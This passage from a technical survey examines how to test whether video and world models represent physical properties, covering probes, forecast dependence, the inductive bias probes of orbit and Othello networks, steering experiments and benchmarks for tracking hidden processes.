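Another control applies the same probe to the model's input. Kneifl and colleagues studied three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, which produce video by gradually removing noise. They simulated balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air, added noise to the videos, and recorded the networks' activations during denoising. For gravity and launch angle, R² was 0.40 to 0.69 higher from the activations than from the input, even at the lowest noise level. The curve of the ball's path in the input contains information about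 gravity, but a linear probe could barely extract it. The comparison therefore suggests that the network, rather than the probe, did the necessary computation.

A probe's result also depends on which regions of the video it reads. A video network keeps a separate vector for each small region, and averaging them all can obscure the signal. Kneifl and colleagues got higher readouts by averaging only the 1–2% of vectors around the object. Equally large regions away from the object gave lower readouts, so the gain did not come simply from averaging fewer vectors.

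Testing the probe on new scenes can show whether it depends on incidental features of the original scenes. Kneifl and colleagues replaced the ball with a can, changed the floor, moved the camera or added balls. They kept the probe's weights and refitted only its scale and offset, using ten videos of the new scene. The median R² was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, but only 0.295 for Open-Sora. On the original scenes with little noise, Open-Sora had matched the other generators on five of six quantities. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that readout on familiar scenes does not distinguish between candidate world models.

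Two further controls, an untrained network and an estimator trained directly on the sensor data, are part of the PokeWorld study.

### What PokeWorld models contain

In PokeWorld, a simulated finger pushes an object whose mass, drag coefficient and contact stiffness change from episode to episode while its appearance stays the same. At every step, the simulator outputs a small greyscale frame, the finger's position and velocity, and touch readings, including the peak force.

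Tan and colleagues first trained a supervised estimator to predict the three hidden properties (mass, drag and stiffness) from 16 steps of sensor data. A low score suggests that the sensors, not the world model, may be the problem. With all the sensors, on windows that included contact, the estimator reached an R² of 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. Drag was hard to recover because these windows rarely contain a free glide. On pure glides, the estimator reached an R² of 0.99 for drag from the frames alone.

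They then trained world models on 4,000 episodes of 64 steps each, using three random seeds for each design. Each model encodes the current step, summarises the history in a latent state, and predicts its own encodings 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some models must also predict future touch readings or finger motion. The designs shared the same data, architecture and amount of computation. On contact windows, ridge probes gave these average readouts:

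| Sensors received | Sensors predicted | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Camera, touch, finger motion | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Camera | Touch, finger motion | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Camera, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

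When a model received touch but did not have to predict it, the stiffness readout was about zero. The readout was 0.43 when a model predicted touch without receiving it, and 0.50 when it did both. When Tan and colleagues removed the contact frames from the touch-prediction loss, the stiffness readout of the model with all sensors fell to zero.

The training loss explains this pattern. With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the latent state, so storing a property reduces the loss only if the property changes that average. Stiffness changes the force peak but hardly changes future frames. A model that receives touch without predicting it can discard the touch signal, because it only has to predict its own encodings.

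A world model can recover a property that the supervised estimator misses, so a poor result from one estimator is weak evidence that the property cannot be recovered. Given actions and the object's path from the frames, but no touch, the estimator had an R² of about zero for stiffness, while the camera-only world model that predicted touch reached 0.43. The world model also saw the finger, whose recoil probably carries information about stiffness.

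Predicting further ahead improved the readout of position and velocity. Tan and colleagues compared camera-only models that predicted only one step ahead with ones that predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. With plain greyscale frames and the weaker of two regularisation settings, position readout rose from 0.85 to 0.99 and velocity readout from 0.30 to 0.64. With the stronger setting, position readout rose from 0.05 to 0.90. Three separate one-step predictions with the same total weight in the loss gave smaller gains, so the longer horizon itself made a difference. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so without drag, a speed difference of 0.1 units per second changes the object's position by only 0.005 units after one step but by 0.08 units after sixteen.

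### Measuring forecast dependence

To find out whether a forecast uses a property, Tan and colleagues compare how the forecast and the true outcome change with it. They regress each on the property, controlling for the starting state and the other hidden properties, and divide one slope by the other:

S = (slope of the forecast) / (slope of the true outcome)

Suppose raising the drag coefficient by 1 shortens the true glide by 10 centimetres and the predicted glide by 8. The slope ratio S is then 0.8. A ratio of 1 means the predicted glide changes with drag as much as the true glide does, 0 means it does not change with drag, and a negative ratio means it changes in the wrong direction.

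A slope ratio of 1 does not guarantee an accurate forecast, since every predicted glide could be 20 centimetres too short. Tan and colleagues therefore also measure the error of the predicted effect of an action. They simulate two actions from the same starting state, such as pushing and applying no force, and take the difference in outcome, Δy. If the model predicts Δŷ, the error is

E = Σ(Δŷ − Δy)² / ΣΔy²

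A perfect prediction gives 0, and predicting no effect gives 1.

### When readout and forecasts disagree

The PokeWorld model that received and predicted every sensor had a drag readout of only 0.12 on contact windows. But its 16-step forecasts of free glides had a slope ratio of 1.04 for drag, very close to the correct value of 1, although the predicted glides were somewhat too short overall. Judging the model by the contact readout alone would therefore underestimate it.

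The choice of windows partly explains this disagreement. On glides, where the forecasts were made, the drag readout was much higher than on contact windows, though still well below the supervised estimator's 0.99. In another test, the forecast began just as the finger let go of a pushed object, before there was any glide to observe, and the same model's slope ratio was about zero. Tests of both readout and forecast dependence should therefore use situations where the property matters and the model has had a chance to infer it.

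The opposite disagreement, where a probe recovers a property but the model predicts its effect wrongly, is harder to dismiss. Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets chosen to make the hidden properties easy to read. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed, which is proportional to the drag coefficient. On glides, a probe recovered drag from this model almost perfectly, but the model predicted longer glides as drag increased, instead of shorter ones.

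If we ranked these two models by drag readout, we would choose the one whose glide forecasts change with drag in the wrong direction. Unlike the other model, the one with extra targets also receives the object's position and velocity and has a more flexible prediction head, the part of the network that turns the latent state into a forecast. Tan and colleagues ran a closer comparison with three models that share these features: a baseline, the model with extra targets, and a model that receives the true hidden properties.

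| Property | Measurement | Baseline | Extra targets | True properties given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| | Slope ratio, effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| | Error, effect of a push | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Stiffness | Readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| | Slope ratio, push versus retreat | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| | Error, push versus retreat | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
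| Drag | Readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| | Slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

Readout is informative here because it ranks the models in the same order as the slope ratio for every property, but it does not show how large the benefit will be. The extra targets raised the mass readout from 0.10 to 0.48 without reducing the error in the predicted effect of a push. On this prediction, all three models did worse than always guessing the average effect from a separate set of simulated pushes, which gives an error of 0.51. For stiffness, a higher readout did go with a lower error, and Tan and colleagues point out that peak force was already one of the prediction targets.

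### Replacing the prediction head

A model might predict pushes badly because its latent state lacks the necessary information or because its head does not use it well. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues froze the trained models and attached new heads. Each head received the latent state, the current positions and velocities of the finger and object, and the planned actions. They trained the heads on pairs of simulated outcomes from the same starting state, one with a push and one without.

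One version of the head learned to predict the future encodings, as in ordinary training. The other learned to predict how the push changed the object's displacement. On the model with extra targets, the error was 0.34 for the first version and 0.19 for the second. When the heads were given the true hidden properties, the error fell only to 0.33 for the first version and to 0.15 for the second. A separate network that received the true properties and the current state also reached 0.15.

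In the same experiment on the baseline, a head trained on the effect of the push also had an error of 0.19, although the slope ratio for mass was only 0.06 there, compared with 0.60 on the model with extra targets. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new training objective. The extra information about mass contributed little, because the head could already predict much of the effect from the positions, velocities and actions.

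The frozen model was the same in each comparison, so a bad forecast from one head did not show that the latent state lacked the information needed for a better one. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* similarly argues that denying a model has a robust world model requires either evidence from its internals or a reason to think the behavioural tests fully elicited its abilities. The new objective is also limited in practice because it needs the outcomes of two actions from exactly the same state. A simulator can produce these by replaying the state, but ordinary robot recordings do not contain them.

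### Tests on real robots

Tan and colleagues repeated the sensor experiment on RH20T, a dataset of real robot manipulation with camera images and force readings from the robot's wrist. RH20T has no labels for mass, drag or stiffness, so they tested whether probes could recover the force itself on tasks the models had not been trained on.

For the robot with the most data, the readout scored −0.16 on a model that received force but did not predict it, and 0.88 on a model that did both. An untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91 because its random weights still passed the force signal through. Training on force prediction therefore preserved information already in the input, while training without it made that information unreadable.

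Forecasting force 0.4 seconds ahead is a harder test. The model that received and predicted force scored 0.47, about the same as a network trained directly on the sensor history (0.46) and better than the untrained network (0.38). On a second robot, tested with one seed, the model that received and predicted force was again the only one with a positive force readout on new tasks.

As in PokeWorld, receiving a signal in the robot experiment was not enough to keep it readable. Predicting force from camera images alone also failed to make force readable, with a readout of −0.21, whereas predicting touch from images had made stiffness readable in the simulator. A sensor measures force directly, so this experiment provides no direct evidence about hidden properties such as mass.

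### Training a model to represent the physical state

If a property is hard to read from the latent state, an obvious remedy is to train the state to predict it. *JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot that handled objects in 22 configurations. The baseline model learned to predict its own future latent states from images and actions. A second version also learned to predict the objects' true positions and orientations from the latent state.

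Adding state targets raised the readout of the handled object's position from 0.978 to 0.991. To measure how predictable the latent states were, Wen and colleagues trained a new predictor on each frozen encoder and compared its multi-step error with the error from assuming no change. The relative error was 0.361 for the baseline and 0.373 with state targets, and success at the robot's tasks was also almost unchanged. Their own method, JEPA-x, trains image and state encoders together so that predictions from each encoder match the future encodings of both. It reduced the relative error to 0.104 and left the position readout at 0.978.

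The baseline's readout was already so high that the state targets could improve it only slightly. In a separate block-moving environment, state targets raised the position readout from 0.879 to 0.983 and lowered the relative error from 0.507 to 0.393. So they can help prediction, at least where the original readout has more room to improve. But JEPA-x had an almost identical readout of 0.982 in that environment and a much lower error of 0.269, so ranking the models by position readout would have missed this difference in error.

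### Friction, elasticity and viscosity in video models

PokeWorld's models have only about five million parameters. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, tested two large models trained on general video: DynamiCrafter, a video generator, and V-JEPA-2, which learns by predicting latent states. They wanted to recover the elasticity of a bouncing ball, the viscosity of a spreading liquid and the friction on a sliding object.

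For each property, the researchers trained a readout on 10,000 simulated videos, then tested it on new simulated videos and on 100 real ones. The readout learned which parts of the frozen network's activations to attend to and passed them through a neural network. The researchers also built an oracle that measured each property's visual cue directly. For elasticity, the cue was the height of the bounce relative to the drop. A ball that falls from 1 metre and rebounds to 0.64 metres has an elasticity of √0.64 = 0.8.

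The table shows the correlation between predicted and true values. Errors of scale do not affect correlation, so a method that always predicted half the true friction could still score 1.

| Property | Test videos | Oracle | DynamiCrafter | V-JEPA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Simulated | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| | Real | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Viscosity | Simulated | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
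| | Real | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Friction | Simulated | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| | Real | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On simulated videos, both models did nearly as well as the oracle, but on real videos they did much worse. Zhan and colleagues then retrained the friction readouts on real videos of other objects and surfaces. The correlation on the real test videos rose to 0.80 for DynamiCrafter and 0.73 for V-JEPA-2. The video models had not changed, so their activations must have contained useful information about friction that the original readouts did not extract.

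The high scores do not show that either video model computes friction. The readout was flexible and trained on thousands of labelled videos, so it may have learned to calculate friction itself from positions at different times. The tests also did not check whether the generator's own videos depend on friction in the right way.

### Changing the latent state

Another way to test whether a model uses a property is to change the part of the latent state that represents it and see whether the output changes. The output has to be measured independently of the probe that supplied the change, as *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) illustrates. Alam trained a linear probe on a video network to classify events as physically possible or impossible, then added a multiple α of the probe's normalised weight vector to the network's activations. A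 large enough α made the same probe classify every video as impossible.

But if w is the probe's weight vector, then

w·(h + αw/|w|) = w·h + α|w|

The probe's score has to rise whether or not the network uses the property. Adding the vector after the probed layer did not change the probe's classification because later layers do not feed back into earlier ones. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the network uses this direction to judge whether an event is possible.

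Joseph and colleagues changed the direction of motion represented in V-JEPA 2. When they shifted the activations along one probe's direction, the result was still more than 80 degrees from the intended angle on average, close to the 90 degrees expected from guessing. Shifting them along dozens of directions at once reduced the error to less than half a degree. This shows that the network represents the direction of motion across many dimensions. It does not show that the model's predictions rely on that representation, because they measured success by decoding the direction of motion.

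Blocking attention between nearby parts of the video, in the layers where direction becomes readable, reduced the readout of direction from 0.97 to 0.14. It also reduced a probe's accuracy in distinguishing possible from impossible events, from 78.3% to 61.7%. Image classification barely changed. The blocked connections are therefore important for forming these representations, but this result doesn't show how the model uses them afterwards.

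Kneifl and colleagues measured the effect on the generated video. They selected random seeds for which the generator made a ball roll left, then moved the generator's activations towards a probe's "right" direction during the early, noisy part of generation. In all three generators, this reversed the ball's motion more often than a text prompt asking for a ball rolling right. Moving the activations towards "left" never made the ball roll right, so the reversals were not just caused by disturbing the network.

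This is good evidence that the generators use the representation of rolling direction, but Kneifl and colleagues could not get similar evidence for other properties. Their accurate probes for those properties relied on activations averaged over many positions, and adding a single averaged vector at every position did not produce usable steering. Probes that kept every position separate had too few training videos to work well.

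## Testing a predictor for the law behind its data

Forecast dependence shows whether a model uses a hidden property in its usual predictions. Another criterion is whether the model can answer new questions that depend on the same hidden state. Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be, but Newton's law of gravitation also explained tides and falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law of gravitation.

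The test relies on the fact that a few examples never determine a rule. A learner given labels for three orbits could label the rest in many ways, and its inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of those ways over others. If the learner has found the state behind its data, it should give the same label to any two histories that lead to the same state.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes in the previous section, it does not read the latent state. The tester first proposes a state φ(x) for each input x, such as the board position that a list of moves leads to. The tester then gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a copy of the model (trains it a little further) on a small set of labelled inputs. The fine-tuned copy labels inputs it was not fine-tuned on. The tester repeats this with many sets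 of random labels, then compares the answers in pairs.

Let m_D(x) be the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset D gives to input x. The two scores are

R-IB = P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

where the probabilities are over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often inputs in the same state get the same label, and D-IB how often inputs in different states get different labels. Neither score measures accuracy, because the examples don't determine the label of a state that they leave out.

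For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and can move right, move left or stay. A faulty model counts the moves to the right and ignores the moves to the left. The tester fine-tunes it on two examples, "right, stay" (position 2) and "stay, right, right" (position 3), once for each possible pair of labels. The fine-tuned copies then label four new sequences:

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Right (position 2) | Right, right, left (position 2) | Right, right (position 3) | Right, stay, right (position 3) |
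|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sequences that end in position 2 have the same label in two rows, and the two that end in position 3 have the same label in all four rows, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. There are four pairs in which the two sequences end in different positions, which makes 16 comparisons over the four rows. The labels agree in 12 of them, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

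A model that tracked the position correctly would score 1 on R-IB but 0.5 on D-IB, because two different states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In this example, 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB would do that, and the faulty model would get 0.5 on both. Neither score is enough alone, because a model that gives every input the same label gets a perfect R-IB, and one that labels at random gets a perfect rescaled D-IB.

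For continuous quantities such as position and velocity, two inputs almost never have exactly the same state, so Vafa and colleagues compare the model with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the oracle usually gives two orbits similar values, the model should too.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, which the network treats as separate symbols, or tokens. When the network predicted the planets' next positions, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that nothing moves. For predictions 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

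The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets of linear functions of the true state, it often predicted similar values for orbits in very different states and different values for orbits in similar states.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. The researchers had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses. The poor predictions therefore weren't caused by missing information about a planet's mass, which its path around a much heavier star does not reveal.

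In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 two-body systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. Newton's law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², but five samples of the predictions gave five other formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))  and  F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance r. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle, so the force examples were enough for a learner that already had the state.

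Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search over sines, cosines and exponentials will fit some odd formula to almost any inaccurate predictions. The safer conclusion is that no simple law describes the network's predictions. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. For that network, the search gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

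### Lattices and Othello

The yes-or-no version of the test suits systems with separate states, such as a lattice (a line of positions, as in the example above) or Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on a board of 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next move. Each network's top-rated move was legal every time on a five-position lattice and 99.2% to 99.9% of the time in Othello. The table gives the rescaled scores and the accuracy on a new task, identifying whether black or white had more tiles.

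| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB | New Othello task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79% |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90% |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |

The transformer had the lowest scores on the lattice. The other four designs update a running summary after each move, which may make a position easier to track.

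A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without knowing the whole board, because many different boards allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues computed D-IB separately for such boards, the transformer scored 0.46, compared with 0.62 for boards that allow different moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same moves as the correct one.

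The networks also keep some information about the rest of the board. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later, so a predictor of the whole game has to distinguish them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) measured which parts of the training signal taught an Othello transformer about each square. The next prediction provided no measurable signal about squares that did not affect the next legal moves. The signal about those squares came from predictions later in the game, which draw on the network's earlier internal vectors, and from other positions in the game where the squares did matter, because the network uses the same weights at every move. Probes recovered these squares better than chance but less accurately than squares that affected the next move.

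### Scores and performance on new tasks

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether networks with better scores learn new tasks better. Besides asking who had more tiles, they used a task about whether black had more pieces in the top or bottom half of the board and another about black's pieces along the edge. They summarised the Othello scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and compared this ratio with accuracy across ten networks, the five in the table and five untrained copies.

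They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three tasks, without signs, and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. Correlations recalculated from the published scores have the same sizes but are all negative, so networks with a higher ratio did worse on the new tasks.

The untrained RNN accounts for much of the negative correlation. Its R-IB of 0.23 and D-IB of 0.99 are close to what random labelling would give, but dividing 0.23 by 1 − 0.99 gives a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5. It also had the lowest accuracy on two of the three tasks. Without it, the correlations are still negative, at about −0.4 to −0.6. Among the five trained networks, the RNN had the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on every task.

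R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, with correlations of 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77. This is some evidence that networks that treat equal states alike learn new tasks better, but it comes from only ten networks and one game. Training on Othello moves raised the accuracy of all five designs on all three tasks. But it left the transformer's R-IB at about 0.70 and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62, so choosing by these scores would have favoured the untrained transformer.

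### Ellipses or forces

The orbit network may have failed to learn forces because it represented positions badly. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. Each of the 7,000 coordinate values starts training as a random vector, so at first the vectors for neighbouring values are no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of about 0.86. For values spread evenly from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. The network must distinguish positions much better than this to predict orbits so well, but in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

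In small tests on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained variance followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of coordinate values and D the number of training tokens. Halving V reduces the unexplained variance by a factor of 2.5, while doubling the data reduces it by a factor of 2.2.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but small errors build up over a rollout until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct imperfect inputs. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than tokens at every training set size tested.

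The next change was to the context length, the number of past positions that the network receives. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} − GMΔt² r_t/|r_t|³

where r_t is the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. A network that receives only two positions has to calculate something like the last term. A network that receives a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The readouts (R²) agree with this account:

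| Past positions received | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with longer contexts also made more accurate forecasts, so choosing by fit would select the ellipse-fitting network over the one that represents forces more precisely. Liu and colleagues attribute the greater accuracy to the way longer contexts reduce the effect of noise. If each position is off by 0.01 in their units and the time step is 0.2, the velocity calculated from two positions is off by √2 × 0.01/0.2, or about 0.07. That is 7% of the speed of a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1. With a hundred positions, most of these errors average out.

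The short context worked in simulations that were simpler than the original ones, because every star had the same mass. If the mass varied, two positions would give the planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so the network would need at least three positions. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not fine-tune their networks on forces. They speculate that a force-based model would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but did not test this.

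### Forecasts and forces after fine-tuning

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of an orbit transformer, about as large as the original, on 100,000 two-body systems. They then fine-tuned each version on forces, with 25 force values per orbit, for eight planets at two time steps. The table shows the squared error of the forecasts and the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces. The average cosine is 1 if the two always point the same way and 0 if they are always at right angles.

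| Version | Forecast error (AU²) | Force-direction cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute coordinates | 1.076 | 0.337 |
| Absolute coordinates, trained to report angular momentum | 0.144 | 0.363 |
| Coordinates relative to the star | 0.203 | 0.373 |
| Relative, with temporal training | 0.140 | 0.544 |
| Relative, with pairwise geometry | 0.063 | 0.246 |
| Relative, with both | 0.144 | 0.285 |

Temporal training teaches the network to predict how its representation of a body changes from one frame to the next. Pairwise geometry is an added component that suggests each body's next movement from its distance and motion relative to the other bodies. The version with pairwise geometry alone had the lowest forecast error but the least accurate force directions in the table. Choosing by forecast error would therefore have been a mistake for anyone who wanted to learn forces from a few examples.

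This ranking is provisional because the forecast errors are averages over three training runs, while the force results come from one, and the cosines vary widely between orbits. The cosine can also overstate a model's accuracy. For one elongated orbit, Christou and colleagues replaced the predictions of some force-trained networks with each network's average force, a constant vector, and the cosine rose from 0.373 to 0.388.

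### Limits of the test

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the tester has to propose the right state in advance. This is easy for Othello and orbits, but a low score does not show which state the model uses instead. They found the pattern of legal moves only because they thought to look for it. The yes-or-no version avoids Miller's problem of language dependence, since it depends only on which inputs share a state, not on how anyone describes the states. The version for orbits still has this problem, because a linear function of mass and velocity is generally not a linear function of mass and momentum.

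Fine-tuning also changes the model, so a score depends partly on how the tester fine-tuned it, and a ranking from one fine-tuning procedure may not hold for another. After 10 training steps on the Othello examples, the LSTM had the highest R-IB of the five trained networks, at 0.81. After 100 steps it had the lowest, at 0.56. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85.

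A more basic objection is that an ellipse-fitting model is not wrong about its data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation, so every training orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws and Newton's law fit such data equally well. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Kepler gained real understanding by deriving the recorded positions from a compact geometric model. On this view, a network that did the same would understand more than one that drew a smooth curve through the records.

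A perfect score on the yes-or-no test could not distinguish Newton's theory from Kepler's. Around a given star, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and those three determine its position and velocity. Two planets are therefore in the same state in Newton's description exactly when they are in the same state in Kepler's. Telling the theories apart requires a different kind of recording, such as one of a planet pulling another off its ellipse, as Neptune did to Uranus.

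## Keeping track of what the camera does not see

The simulated planets in the previous section were always in view, but a robot's camera often loses sight of things that can keep changing while hidden. To test a model's persistence through such gaps, researchers start a process, hide it by turning the camera away or placing something in front of it, and check whether the model shows it at the correct stage when it comes back into view.

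Suppose a tap fills a glass at 1 centimetre per second. The camera turns away when the water is 3 centimetres deep and returns 4 seconds later, when the water should be 7 centimetres deep. The camera's configuration π_t, introduced at the start, affects the frame but not the next state of the world, so turning the camera cannot change the water level. A model that resumes the filling from where it was when the camera turned away would wrongly show 3 centimetres when the camera returns.

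Ordinary video scores hardly penalize this mistake. Every frame is sharp, and the water rises smoothly whenever it is visible. FVD would probably change little, since real videos contain glasses filled to every level. Pixel error would rise, but only slightly, because the missing water covers a small patch of a few frames. A score for visual consistency could even improve, because the glass looks just as it did before the camera turned. The same is true when a candle burns behind a screen for an hour and reappears at its old height.

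### Hiding a process partway through

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduces StEvo-Bench, a benchmark of 225 such tasks. Each task starts from an image and an instruction that sets off a process, such as tipping the first domino in a row. For ordinary video generators, the instruction also includes blocking the view with cardboard or a curtain, or turning off the light, and later restoring the view. For generators that accept camera commands, the researchers turn the camera away and back.

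A video does not test persistence if the finger misses the domino or the camera never turns, so Ma and colleagues first check that the process started and that the view was blocked. They discard any video that fails either check and assess the rest for progress (the process moved in the right direction while hidden), physics (nothing impossible happened) and coherence (nothing vanished, jumped or changed without a cause). A video succeeds only if it passes all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that answers questions about video, makes each judgement separately. The table shows the percentage of the remaining videos that passed.

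| Model | Accepts camera commands | Success | Progress | Physics | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | No | 8.7 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 |
| Sora 2 Pro | No | 8.1 | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 |
| Wan 2.2 | No | 0.9 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | No | 0.9 | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | No | 0.5 | 1.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| Genie 3 | Yes | 0.0 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Hunyuan-WorldPlay | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
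| LingBot-World | Yes | 0.0 | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 |
| GEN3C | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 82.4 |

Hunyuan-WorldPlay has the highest coherence score, so someone who looked at coherence alone would have picked it, but it never advanced a process that was out of view. A frozen scene is perfectly coherent, and the physics check flags only violations, not missing change.

The generators can often produce these processes when nothing blocks the view. For Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro together, progress fell from 84.6% in full view to 17.4% when the process was hidden, and success fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the models' separate scores in the table for hidden processes average about 15% for progress and 8% for success. When camera-controlled models did continue a process, they tended not to follow the camera command. In one video, the camera should have turned right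 but instead tilted up slightly to follow a rocket launch.

Discarding failed videos separates the causes of failure, but it also means the models are scored on different tasks. CogVideoX blocked the view properly in only 22% of cases, which leaves at most about 50 tasks, while Veo 3 did so in 82%. All four camera-controlled models have a success rate of zero, so the success rate cannot be used to choose between them.

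### Turning the camera away and back

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a larger test, WRBench, with 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one scene, a cat on a bedroom floor jumps onto the bed while the camera looks elsewhere. The cat should be on the bed when the camera returns, but in generated videos it may still be on the floor, have vanished, or have split in two. Sometimes the cat moves along with the camera and never leaves the view.

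The models fall into four groups by the kind of control they accept. The first group re-renders an existing video of the scene along a new camera path. The second uses a stored geometric record of the scene, such as a cloud of 3D points. The third receives camera or action commands and computes the new view internally, and the fourth receives only a text prompt.

Lu and colleagues separately score whether the camera moved as requested, whether the frames are intact, whether the event looks right while visible, whether the object left the view and came back clearly enough to judge, and whether it came back in the right place and state. They score place and state only for the 2,073 of 9,600 videos in which the object left and returned.

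To score the returned state, they ask another model that can interpret video, Qwen-3.5-9B, yes-or-no questions and use the probability it assigns to each answer. Suppose it assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked whether the cat is on the bed, and 0.3 when asked whether the cat is still on the floor. The correct answer to the second question is "no", so it counts as 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the average score is 0.75. Because the score averages probabilities, 0.62 does not mean that 62% of events ended correctly. A judging model that gave even odds on every question would produce a score of 0.5.

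Lu and colleagues found that models typically bring an object back in the state it was in when the camera last showed it. Better camera control made this failure easier to observe but did not fix it. GEN3C brought the object back in 73% of its videos and scored 0.64 for its state. Hailuo 2.3, a prompt-only model, scored highest for visible state, at 0.76, but brought the object back in only 6% of videos because it mostly kept the object on screen.

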